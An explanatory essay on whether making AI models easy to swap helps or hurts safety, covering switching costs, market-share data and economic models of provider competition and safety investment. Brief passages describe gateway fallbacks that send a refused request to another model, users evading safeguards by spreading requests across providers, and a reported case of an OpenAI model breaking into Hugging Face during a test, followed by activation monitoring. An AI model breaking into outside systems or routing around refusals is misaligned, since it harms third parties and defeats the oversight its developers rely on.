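# Does making AI models easy to swap help or hurt safety?

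## What it takes to swap one AI model for another

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence rent their models. A provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs the model and charges for its use, and the customer can often replace it with a rival's. Someone with two chat apps on a phone can switch in a second, while a bank that has built its complaints system around one model may need months. Economists use the term switching cost for everything a customer spends or loses by changing providers, including money, work, time and records. They call it lock-in when this cost keeps a customer with a provider it would otherwise leave.

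Competition authorities have long worried about lock-in because it lets sellers raise prices. With AI models, lock-in may also affect safety. Providers use safeguards such as refusals of dangerous requests, filters, usage limits, monitoring for misuse, and tests before release. People disagree about whether customers who can leave easily push providers to strengthen these safeguards or weaken them. The disagreement is partly theoretical, but it also depends on how hard it is to leave in practice.

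### How an application reaches a model

A company that builds a provider's model into its own product or work (a deployer) usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API). The deployer's software sends a request over the internet to the provider's computers. The request contains a key that identifies the account, the name of the model, standing instructions known as the prompt, and the user's input. The provider runs the model, sends back the answer and charges by the token, which is a fragment of a word. In the simplest arrangement, the provider keeps nothing between requests, so the application sends the whole conversation each time. The deployer can switch models by changing the model name in the request, which is a short string of characters.

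Switching to another company's model requires a new account, a different address for requests and often a different request format. Gateway software handles these differences by translating between an application and several providers, so the deployer can change the model without rewriting the application. OpenRouter, for example, offers hundreds of models through one interface. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the leading marketplace of this kind. A gateway also holds the access keys to every account behind it, which makes it an attractive target for thieves.

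Many gateways contain a router, which picks a model for each request, often with cost in mind. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that some customers of the gateway company Tetrate no longer care which model they get, though Tetrate's co-founder conceded that its router cannot yet fully determine which model suits which task. Gateways also commonly offer a fallback setting, which sends a request to another model when the first one fails or declines. A refusal by one model can therefore lead straight to an answer from another.

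A swap can be an upgrade to the same provider's newer model or a move to a rival's model. Only a move to a rival takes business from the old provider, and much of the evidence doesn't separate the two kinds of swap.

### The layers of switching cost

The request format is the easiest thing to change. Almost every provider now accepts requests in the format that OpenAI made common, according to *What Inference Provider Lock-In Actually Looks Like in Production* (Kurup, 2026), a guide from DigitalOcean, a cloud company that itself sells access to models. This compatibility holds for plain conversation but is less reliable beyond it. When a model wants to use a tool, such as a database search, OpenAI returns the details as text that the application must decode, while Anthropic returns them already decoded and requires the tool's result to follow immediately. Error codes differ too. One difference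 directly affects safety. OpenAI's format has a value indicating that a content filter stopped the answer, but the documentation of Together.ai and Fireworks, two hosts of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run), lists no such value. After a move to either host, code that a deployer wrote to handle blocked answers would never run, and nobody would see an error.

Swapping models may also require changes to the prompts and the code around them. Engineers adjust a prompt to how one model behaves, such as how literally it follows formatting instructions and when it refuses, and the same prompt can produce different behaviour with another model. They also write a harness, the code that feeds the model its instructions and controls which tools it can call. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told Marshall that the harness affects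 results more than the choice among leading models does, and Box now tests models and harnesses together.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured how much code this involves. When a provider retires a model, every application that calls it has to move. Kim searched the public code site GitHub for changes with which developers moved off models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google were retiring, some of them made before the shutdown date and most after it, and had file-level data on 3,931 such changes. The work grows steeply with what a developer has built around the model:

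| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent or tool use | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval from a document store | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

The automatic matching included many changes that were not real migrations. In the smaller set that two people checked by hand, prompt-only applications still needed about seven lines, but agents, retrieval systems and fine-tuned applications needed between 224 and 411. The middle rows of the table are therefore probably too low. These are also open-source projects, many of them small, and a company with auditors and paying customers will do more than edit lines.

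Fine-tuning, in the bottom row, means training a model further on the customer's own examples. The result does not carry over to another base model. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for a shopping agent but found the gain in accuracy insufficient. It later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new model. Kurup notes that a model fine-tuned on OpenAI's service runs only there, since OpenAI does not release the underlying parameters.

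Swapping models is also harder when the provider controls an agent's memory. Long-running agents need to carry their reasoning and notes from one step to the next, and providers increasingly store that material themselves or return it in encrypted form. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from Mozilla.ai, explains that a developer using OpenAI's interface can save an encrypted record of the model's reasoning and send it back to OpenAI later, but cannot read it or translate it for another company's model. Anthropic and Google also encrypt the equivalent records. A developer who wants to stay portable can refuse these features and keep notes in plain text, but this can mean losing performance. When OpenAI turned on persistent reasoning and automatic condensing of long conversations, its GPT-5.6 Sol model went from 13.3% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of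 unfamiliar interactive puzzles, while using a sixth of the output tokens. That is one benchmark, and its organisers leave such provider-specific settings out of their verified scores. Still, even part of such a gain would be a lot to give up for the ability to switch.

Staff habits also make switching harder. People learn how to get good work out of one company's agents, and the finance and on-call teams build routines around its bills and dashboards. Some people become attached to a model's manner. In *Up the Stack*, an essay on where the profits in AI will end up, Narayanan and Kapur note that OpenAI had to bring back its GPT-4o model after users protested its removal. They also suggest, more speculatively, that buyers of writing and other work of judgement cannot easily verify its quality even after receiving it, so they rely on reputation and stay with the same provider even when switching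 would cost almost nothing.

Contracts are a smaller obstacle to switching than one might expect. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell pay-as-you-go access by default. Large customers may sign multi-year agreements, commit to minimum spending or prepay for credits. A firm that gets an assistant bundled with office software it already pays for will also find any rival expensive by comparison. But even a customer with no contract may still have all the technical problems above.

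The last layer is testing and approval, which the customer has to repeat for every new model, however good its gateway is. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer Verint, which makes customer-service software, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. An internal review first ruled out many models over bias, data location, licensing or hosting cost, leaving eleven. Two OpenAI open-weight models then failed because they could not reliably produce the XML layout the product needs. The team compared the others with the old model on correctness, speed, style and how often they answered "I don't know". It also graded a sample of answers by hand to learn how far it could trust the automatic scores. Verint chose two models, one for most of the traffic and another for processing files.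 It faces a migration like this roughly every twelve months.

Verint had surprisingly little trouble with the prompt. The team tried adapting it by hand, with Amazon's prompt-rewriting tool and with an automatic optimiser, but none of the new versions was clearly better than the one written for the old model. Prompts may carry over unusually easily in a system that answers questions strictly from supplied documents. But the case suggests that finding out whether a prompt needs rewriting takes more work than rewriting it. Kurup similarly concludes that an automated test suite protects a customer against lock-in better than a gateway does. Few of the developers in Kim's sample seem to have had such a suite, since 4.5% of their messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite.

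### How long a swap takes

The best recent figures on companies come from an October 2026 VentureBeat survey, which Marshall reports. The respondents work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees, and 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system (one that customers or staff already depend on) in the past twelve months while keeping the surrounding application. Of that 47%, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond the change of model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort.

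The new model did as well as the old one or better in 55% of cases. In the other 45%, either performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the original model.

VentureBeat did not ask why companies swapped models, which parts they reworked or whether they used a gateway. The question, as Marshall reports it, counts upgrades to another model from the same provider together with moves to a competitor. The figures also leave out companies that considered the work involved and decided not to swap. For both reasons, the survey probably understates the work of leaving a provider, though nobody can say by how much.

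By contrast, *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between the two companies' coding models minimal. Its author, Kharazian, is an economist at Ramp, which issues corporate cards and sees what American businesses pay for. Both descriptions can be right, because the difficulty depends on how the model is used. A programmer can use one coding assistant on the employer's files today and a different one tomorrow, whereas a production system has prompts, parsers and tests developed around one model. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, told a VentureBeat audience that he would let a small model finish what a large one had begun on an open-source coding challenge, but in production would "probably stick to the existing model".

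### How fast customers move

Market shares have moved very fast. In January 2026, 19.5% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 35.9% paid OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic went ahead in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic was at 44.8% and OpenAI at 40.6%, and SpaceXAI had gained 2.2 points in a month to reach 6.3%. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) describes the whole category as having low lock-in.

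Customers have mostly been adding a second provider rather than leaving their first. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, using January figures, found that about 4% of customers cancelled each month at both companies, with no sign of a rush out of OpenAI, and that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. In October, only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of businesses must have been paying both companies, compared with 16% in January. In May, however, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor. OpenAI did lose ground that spring, and there may have been a real wave of departures that later reversed, or the report may have used "switched" more loosely.

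As Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*, Ramp's index counts a business as an adopter if it made any payment during the month. The index doesn't measure how much work goes to each provider. A company that pays two providers can shift most of its work from one to the other without being counted as having left the first, and it has already dealt with several of the layers above. Volume matters a great deal because, by Kharazian's count, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms in the data.

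Demirer and colleagues studied how much models were used, drawing on OpenRouter's public statistics and Microsoft's records of firms that call models through Azure. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025. None of the ten most-used models in December 2025 existed that February. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the use it gained came almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed. More than half of the firms on Azure used a single model in any given month, and most of those that used several put over 90% of their use on one, a pattern the researchers interpret as experimentation.

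A more recent survey by the software company F5, cited in International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026), found an average of seven models per organisation. This conflicts with Demirer and colleagues' finding less than it seems to. F5 counted the models each organisation had, and a firm with seven can still depend on one. Demirer and colleagues measured how firms divided their use among models, and did so a year earlier on a single cloud.

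Customers respond less to price than one would expect if switching were easy. Open-weight models cost roughly 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic at the end of 2025. *State of AI* (2026), a study of the same marketplace, concludes that even drastic differences in cost do not fully shift demand. In *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, MIT FutureTech researchers report their surprise that old models keep users on a platform where switching takes no effort. They offer two possible explanations: hidden switching costs, and real differences between models that benchmarks miss. The usage data can't distinguish between them.

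Kim's study comes closest to showing what customers do when deciding whether to leave a provider. When a provider retires a model, customers have to change something anyway, so they must do much of the work of leaving even if they stay. Of the 2,236 changes where the developer named the new model, only 8% were to a different provider, and another 16% added one alongside the first. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest. This result is discouraging for anyone who expects customers to punish a careless provider, although a retired model is a fairly mild grievance.

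### Which way the costs are heading

Switching models is getting easier. Common request formats and gateways have already removed most of the work at the bottom layer, and coding agents may do the same for the next layer up. In Kim's data, 43% of the changes carried the mark of an AI assistant. Software that can rewrite prompts and parsers in an afternoon removes much of the labour of a migration, though the result still needs checking. Individuals can use memory-import tools, which involve asking the old assistant to write out what it has stored and giving the text to the new one. This carries over facts and preferences. According to the Mozilla.ai article, however, plain-text handovers in general reconstruct the earlier state rather than transfer it, and whatever the old provider keeps encrypted stays behind.

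Large customers have reasons to want models that are easier to swap. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella warned companies that they give AI providers both money and the know-how that staff reveal when they correct a model's mistakes. He urged companies to keep their data and use "orchestration layers" that let them change provider. Microsoft sells such layers. Replying in the competition-policy outlet ProMarket, Javaid Sofi agreed with Nadella about models but observed that his advice would steer customers to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which profits whichever model wins. Sofi concluded that customers must be able to move between clouds too.

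Providers, however, have a strong reason to sell things that are hard to swap, as Narayanan and Kapur explain at length. Leading models perform alike, cost their makers about the same to run and are easy to exchange. Economic theory predicts that sellers of identical goods will compete the price down to the cost of producing one more unit. At such prices, AI companies could not recover the estimated $4 trillion to $8 trillion that will go into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. They can make switching harder by what Narayanan and Kapur call moving up the stack, from bare models to products, and from products to agents that work inside a company much as an employee does. An agent present in every team accumulates unwritten knowledge of how the organisation works. Unless someone has designed the agent to be portable, they argue, the company in effect cannot get rid of it.

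The essay is a forecast, and it includes reasons the forecast might be wrong. Experienced buyers will demand portability before they sign. Most of the data that would bind a customer already sits in older business systems that the AI companies do not control, and open standards may keep the layer that coordinates agents thin and easy to replace. Mozilla.ai is building a tool for developers who want to avoid provider-held state, so it has an interest in emphasizing the danger. But the technical facts it reports are not in much doubt, and they support the essay's forecast.

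Both trends will probably continue. An application that sends self-contained requests will get easier to move, and an agent that has worked for a company for a year will get harder to move. Which trend describes the typical customer depends on where the money is spent. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Their assistants work mainly on files the customer holds, so most of the spending may for now be on tools that are easy to move. That could change within a year or two if the agents begin to keep their own records, and legislators may also pass portability rules.

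### Harm to the buyer and harm to others

A model can harm its buyer, the company that pays for it, by promising a refund the company never offered, leaking a confidential file or saying something that ends up in the newspapers. It can also harm others who had no part in the sale, by helping a user commit fraud, break into a hospital's network or make a pathogen, or by causing catastrophic damage if its makers fail to control it.

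Buyers check models carefully for harm to themselves but have little reason to check for harm to others. Verint examined candidate models for privacy, bias, legal compliance and wrong answers. The criteria that Casey and colleagues list do not include whether a model would help a stranger commit a crime, which is unsurprising for a product that assists call-centre staff. The two kinds of harm can overlap. A leak of customer records hurts both the company and its customers, and a court case or news story can turn harm to others into harm to the buyer. Without such a link, the buyer is not affected by the harm to others.

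If switching to another provider's model costs a customer $100,000, the customer will put up with any shortcoming that costs it less than that and leave over one that costs it more. If switching costs only $1,000, the provider has to attend to much smaller complaints from the customer. Cheaper switching therefore gives the provider a reason to take more care when careless work hurts the customer. But it also gives the provider a reason to loosen a safeguard that protects outsiders, if all the customer notices is a refused request or a slower answer.

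Views on easy switching fall into four positions, and a person can hold more than one. Some people argue that it makes providers safer, because a company that can lose its customers quickly has to be careful with them. Others argue that it weakens safeguards, because customers frustrated by a provider's refusals and delays will move to one with fewer of them. A related concern is that when use is spread over many providers, someone refused by one model can try the next, and no provider sees enough of that person's requests to notice what they are doing. Finally, some hold that every organisation that relies on AI should keep a second provider ready, because only a customer with an alternative can stop relying on a model that has failed, become unavailable or proved dangerous.

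## The case that easy switching makes providers safer

The view that easy switching makes providers safer rests on the economist Albert Hirschman's account of how customers discipline companies, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a company's product gets worse, customers can stop buying it, which Hirschman called exit, or complain to try to get it fixed, which he called voice. Exit costs the company money, which gives managers a reason to find out what went wrong. They can learn that from complaints, but they can more easily ignore a complaint when the customer has nowhere else to go.

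Lock-in makes it hard for customers to leave a provider, which also gives their complaints less force. In a 2007 survey of research on switching costs, the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer described a common pattern of bargains followed by rip-offs, in which sellers attract new customers with low prices, then raise prices once leaving has become expensive. Sellers can then also save money by letting quality fall. Farrell and Klemperer thought the early bargains can be large enough to make up for what follows, so lock-in does not always hurt buyers, but they concluded that it more often weakens competition.

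Early bargains are a poor remedy for lock-in when the concern is safety. A buyer can get a discount when it signs, but the care a provider takes over next year's model comes later and is hard to specify in a contract. Providers retire models so often that a buyer who signs for three years doesn't know which models it will be using for most of that time. The freedom to leave protects the buyer against changes that nobody could have written into the contract.

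The argument looks especially strong for AI because, in Ramp's data, a few customers bring in most of the revenue. A provider would notice losing even one very large customer, and the customer knows this. If that customer could move its work to a rival within weeks, it could demand better protection against leaks, wrong answers or agents that exceed their instructions, and expect to get it.

Researchers have begun to model this argument formally for AI. One group has asked whether competition can make models serve their users even when every provider has its own agenda. Others have studied who in the supply chain will pay to make a model safer.

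### Competing advisers with their own agendas

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a user who has to choose an action without knowing a relevant fact. Several AI models have information about that fact. Each provider has its own preferences about what the user does and designs its model to steer the user accordingly. The providers commit to their models first, much as a company releases a model with fixed parameters. The user then sees which models are available, talks to one or more of them, and acts. The benchmark is a perfectly aligned model, one whose provider wants exactly what the user wants.

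How close the user gets to that benchmark depends on a condition on the providers as a group. Let u(a, y) be how good action a is for the user when the state of the world is y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let U₁(a, y), …, Uₖ(a, y) be how good it is for each of the k providers. The condition requires weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

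u(a, y) − ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c ≤ u(a, y) + ε

The condition is that some weighted average of the providers' preferences matches the user's preferences to within an error of ε. The set of all possible weighted averages is called the convex hull. No single provider's preferences have to be close to the user's, as long as the providers' biases cancel out in the average. Nobody has to know the weights. Adding a provider never makes the condition harder to meet, because its weight can be zero.

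The paper's example is a doctor who consults AI advisers sponsored by drug companies. Each adviser is designed to help the patient but also to get the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two companies, A and B, with one drug each. Half of patients do better on A's drug and half on B's, and only the advisers can identify the better drug for each patient. The scores below are made up and range from 0 to 10.

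| Better drug for the patient | Drug prescribed | Doctor's score | Maker A's score | Maker B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| A | B | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | A | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| B | B | 7 | 4 | 10 |

Each maker's score is the doctor's score plus 3 if the doctor prescribes that maker's drug and minus 3 if the doctor prescribes the rival's. Both makers are badly biased. Even when a patient needs drug B, maker A gives prescribing drug A a score of 6 and prescribing drug B a score of 4. But the average of the two makers' scores equals the doctor's score in every row, so the condition holds with weights of one half and no error.

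Now suppose the doctor uses maker A's adviser, which recommends drug A for everybody. The doctor averages 5 points, maker A averages 8 and maker B averages 2. Maker B can do better by offering an honest adviser. The doctor switches to it, and the doctor and maker B then average 7 each, so the arrangement with everybody on drug A cannot last.

The same reasoning rules out any arrangement that leaves the doctor below 7. Either maker could win the doctor over with honest advice and average 7 points itself. If neither does so, each must already be getting at least 7. The doctor's score is the average of theirs, so it is at least 7 too.

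The paper assumes that the doctor loses nothing by changing advisers, and the result in the example depends on this. If switching lost the doctor the equivalent of 3 points per patient, maker B's honest advice would be worth only 4. The doctor would stay with maker A, whose advice is worth 5, and maker A could go on recommending drug A to everyone.

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, which differ in how the user interacts with the models. In the simplest setting, the user consults every model before each decision. They assume that the user could learn the best action from a perfectly aligned model, which is true, for example, if the model's messages can hold everything the provider knows. Under this assumption, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model in every Nash equilibrium (where no provider can gain by changing only its own model).

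Another result relaxes this assumption, so that a perfectly aligned model need only bring the user's estimates close to the true value of each action. But the user must state honest estimates at every turn of the conversation, then choose partly at random, with better-looking actions more likely. This randomness ensures that small errors in the user's estimates cause only small changes in the user's behavior. The result also requires that the user's information and the models' information each be less useful to someone who already has the other. The user loses up to 2ε, plus further losses from mistaken estimates and from occasionally picking a worse action.

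The remaining result comes closest to how a company buys AI. The user tries every model, picks the one that does best on average and uses only that one, as the doctor did above. The condition on the blend is enough to guarantee that the user again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned model would provide.

In all of these settings the providers must respond to one another, and the paper gives a courtroom example of what happens when they don't. A judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions, the defence lawyer wants acquittals, and their scores add up to the judge's. If each presents evidence as if the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway at those odds. The defence lawyer makes half of the guilty defendants look the same as the innocent ones.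 After hearing both sides, the judge averages 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. A company that consults several models may likewise gain less than it hopes if their providers are not competing to influence its decisions.

Providers in the paper want to influence what the user does, but they earn nothing from being chosen. Real providers also want users to subscribe, which should usually give them another reason to offer what users want, although the theorems do not cover this incentive.

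### Whether real models cancel each other's biases

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on three sets of data. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they had GPT-4.1 mini judge 1,000 scenarios as an ordinary person relying on gut feeling, and treated those scores as the user's preferences. To stand in for the providers, they reworded the prompt 100 times, which gave 100 imperfect copies of those preferences. The best blend of the copies had about 52% lower mean squared error than the best single copy. For MovieLens, a database of film ratings, the user's preferences were real people's average ratings, and the best blend cut the error by about 71%. The third set, OpinionQA, contains answers to opinion surveys from Americans and from nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen respondents on each of four surveys, weighted combinations of the models came closer to a person's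 answers than the best single model.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The tests used a hundred rewordings of one prompt to stand in for companies with rival interests, and in the ETHICS test a language model also stood in for the user. The researchers got similar results when they replaced the rewordings with distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a fan of action films. But the tests measure average error, while the theorems require the error to be small for every action in every state. A blend that is right about most questions and badly wrong about a few would do well in the tests but give the user a weak guarantee.

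The plain average of the models did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single model. This counts against one of the paper's reasons for expecting the condition to hold, that developers all aim at the user's values and miss in random directions, because random errors would cancel in a plain average. These models apparently erred in similar directions, perhaps unsurprisingly, since they came from rewordings of one prompt. Real providers may also share errors because they train on much of the same data. Commercial rivalry like that between drug makers is a better reason to expect the biases to cancel, but none of the three data sets tests it.

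The group also simulated small markets of up to six providers and computed the equilibria. The user never did worse than the theorems allow and often did much better. In most cases, adding a second provider brought a large improvement. If real markets resemble these, a single credible rival would give customers much of the benefit of competition.

The paper acknowledges that its analysis is stylised. Equilibria of such games are hard to compute even in simpler settings, so real companies may not reach them. The analysis also assumes that the user draws the right conclusions from whatever the models reveal, and that providers commit to their models in advance. That last assumption suits a model with fixed parameters better than an agent that changes as it accumulates memory, and the researchers expect that such agents may need a different kind of theory.

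### One model for everybody or one for each user

The first paper models a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) allow for many users with different aims in a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. They find that the outcome depends heavily on whether a provider can treat its users differently.

Suppose a provider can treat each user differently, as with a chatbot that remembers each account holder. The condition then requires that each provider's interests split into separate parts, one per user, and that for each user, some combination of the providers' parts match what that user wants. In every equilibrium, each user then does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model that has the information the relevant providers all have. A provider can win over a badly served user with a better offer without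 changing anyone else's service, so no user stays badly served for long. Only some of the providers need to meet the condition, and adding others that don't does no harm.

The guarantee can fail when each provider has to offer everyone the same model, as with open-weight models and anonymous API access. In the paper's example, two providers serve two users who need the same piece of information. One provider would like the first user to have it but cares more about keeping it from the second. The other provider has the same preferences with the users reversed. Because both users see the same models, anything one learns, the other learns too. Each provider therefore does best by revealing nothing, and switching doesn't help the users because the rival's model is just as uninformative.

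To fix this, Collina and colleagues need a stronger condition. Each provider's interests must be a blend of its users' interests, so that no provider gains from a user doing badly. In the simplest case, it must also be possible to build a model that is best for every user at once, for example by revealing everything the provider knows. When the researchers tested the weaker and stronger conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users, the errors were roughly 30% to 40% larger for the stronger one. Among the political groups, the models were worst at matching people who called themselves very conservative.

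In the personalised setting, existing users also keep their guarantee when a new user arrives whose interests fit nobody's. With one model for everybody, a single newcomer can lead a provider to withhold information that it used to share with all users.

These results are a problem for anyone who wants to rely on switching, because the models that are easiest to swap are the anonymous ones, where the guarantee is weakest. Personalised models work by remembering the user, and stored memory is among the hardest things to move to a rival. In the theorem, a competing provider can offer a badly served user the right personal model from the first day, but in practice it would have to learn about the user from scratch or import the old provider's records. Users therefore need both personalisation and portable records, which tend to conflict today.

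### Who pays when a model causes an accident

Even a provider that wants nothing from its users may sell an unsafe model, because making a model safer costs money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies how that cost is divided when one provider sells access to a model to several deployers who compete for customers. In the paper's example, the deployers are travel agencies that use the same model to run their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider pays nothing.

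The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each deployer over the fee for using the model. Next, each deployer decides how much further safety training to do on its own data. Finally, the deployers decide how much to sell. Each company anticipates the later steps, so the provider knows it can charge more for a safer model because that model will save deployers money.

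Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples it uses. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

k is the number of training examples from the deployer, and n is the number from the provider. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general examples help a travel agency less than examples from its own business. The term a covers costs that remain even with perfect training. The fraction is the avoidable cost of accidents, which shrinks with more training examples, though each one helps less than the one before.

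Every deployer has a target for the total amount of training and does whatever part of it the provider hasn't done. If the provider does more, the deployers do less, but the total never falls.

Competition pushes this target up. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, sells more and takes some customers from its rivals. The agency gains from those customers, but the industry as a whole does not, because they have only moved from one member to another. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

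Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in one deployer's costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to that deployer as to the industry, where m is the number of deployers and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five deployers and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. The factor grows as the products become more alike, which is the closest the main model comes to easier switching. But here travellers switch between agencies, while the agencies all stay with the same provider.

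Deployers can spend more than would maximise profits and still spend too little. Tsoy also calculates a target that includes the benefit consumers get from what they buy. Deployers exceed this target only when competition is intense, and with five deployers and γ at 0.5 they fall slightly short. The target still leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

The provider has weaker incentives. It pays the full cost of its training but recovers only part of what the deployers save, because they bargain over the fee. The deployers would be willing to pay for more training if they acted together, but each bargains alone. But one round of training by the provider benefits every deployer, so the return grows with the number of customers. A provider with enough customers may train so much that the deployers do no training themselves. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may invest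 too little.

A law making the provider pay for some of the accidents may not fix this. In an appendix, Tsoy finds that if part of the existing liability moves from deployers to the provider, the provider raises its fee to cover the new costs and everyone's safety investment stays the same. Adding new liability on top of what deployers already bear can raise investment, but it also reduces the profits that pay for it.

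Competition among deployers reduces those profits too. When more of them share a market of fixed size, each sells less and earns less per sale, so each has less to gain from preventing accidents. With γ at 0.5, going from two deployers to five lowers that gain by almost a third. As the products become more alike, the deployers' target falls at first, then rises once the products are close substitutes. So competition makes deployers spend more than a cartel of the same size would, but a market with more competitors can still end up with less safety training in total. The total rises again only when there are enough deployers for the provider's own investment to replace theirs.

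### What happens when deployers can change provider

In another appendix, which bears more directly on switching between models, Tsoy outlines a market with several providers, where a deployer can threaten to take its business elsewhere. The setup works only if switching has some cost. Otherwise, the providers undercut each other until none earns anything from its customers, and they leave the market until one remains.

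With a moderate switching cost, a deployer's threat to leave gets it a lower fee but not a safer model. A provider decides how much safety training to do based on how much each further example adds to the fee. A better offer from a rival lowers the fee by a fixed amount, so it doesn't change what a further example adds. Easier switching therefore moves money from providers to deployers without improving safety, up to the point where a provider can no longer stay in business. A rival that might enter the market has a similar effect. If that rival is free to match the provider's investment and charges only its costs, the established provider profits only if it serves enough deployers.

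Open-weight models also give deployers more bargaining power without changing what anyone invests. But a deployer that switches to one generally ends up with less safety training in total, because it must now do everything the provider used to do for all its customers.

This result is a less serious problem for the case for easy switching than it first appears, because the appendix leaves out the mechanism that the case depends on. Deployers and providers pair up before anybody invests in safety, and in the simplest version they do so at random, so a provider can't attract more customers by making its model safer. In the doctor's market, honesty wins because the honest adviser gets the doctor's business. The two sets of results are consistent if the threat to leave improves safety only when customers go to the safer provider. When customers use the threat to get a discount, or leave for a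 cheaper model, the provider has less money and no new reason to be careful.

### Harm that customers do not see or do not bear

All of these models assume that customers know what they are getting. The doctor compares the advisers' average results exactly and switches for even a tiny improvement. A real doctor would notice an adviser that recommended drug A to everyone, but might never notice one that tilted one close decision in fifty. Rare failures are even harder to find in a trial. Whether buyers can tell which model is safer is an empirical question that the theorems don't settle.

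Switching also does little to fix a fault that all the providers share. Hirschman warned that competing companies with the same defect can pass unhappy customers around. Each company loses some and gains others, so none sees a reason to change. The condition on the blend is a mathematical version of the same worry. If some of the doctor's patients would do best with exercise and no drug, both makers lose a sale whenever the doctor recommends exercise alone. Both advisers are then biased toward drugs, and no blend of their interests removes that bias. AI providers that charge by the token share a similar interest, since they all earn more when people use their models more.

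A larger gap is that the guarantees Collina and colleagues prove don't protect third parties. They cover only how well the user does, whatever the user's goal. A model perfectly aligned with someone planning a fraud would be good at fraud. If every provider would rather the fraud failed, no weighted blend of their interests matches the fraudster's, and the guarantees don't apply. But the blend can put all its weight on one provider, so a single company whose interests matched the fraudster's would be enough to meet the condition. Competition would then serve the fraudster as well as it serves a doctor.

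Customers sometimes leave over conduct that has not hurt them, as some did in a 2026 consumer boycott. Their leaving could protect outsiders, but that depends on how many customers care and for how long. None of the models includes this behavior.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and covers only lower-impact errors that become steadily rarer as training data grows. Switching providers works against such errors because customers see many small failures and can react to them. It is much less useful against a disaster that comes without warning, because customers may have no time to switch and nothing to gain by it.

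Tsoy's model also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI model less useful to the customer. This is reasonable for a travel agency's chatbot, since nobody wants it to give false legal advice. It does not hold for a safeguard that protects strangers but slows down the customer's legitimate work or blocks some legitimate requests.

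## The case that easy switching wears safeguards down

Most people who run into a safeguard against misuse did not intend to misuse the model. An engineer who asks how a software flaw works in order to fix it may get a refusal meant for attackers. A biology laboratory may have to prove its identity and wait for approval. Customers may also pay more because the provider runs extra software to detect abuse. The people who benefit, such as patients of a hospital that avoids being hacked, are mostly not the provider's customers and never learn that the safeguard helped them.

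Safety monitoring can take considerable computing power. OpenAI's newest monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Classifiers examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. OpenAI made this compulsory for training its most capable models after one of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Since August 2026 it has also monitored its Astra model this way whenever Astra uses tools. In September, heavy use of Astra left OpenAI so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). When capacity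 is that scarce, monitoring uses computers that could otherwise serve paying customers.

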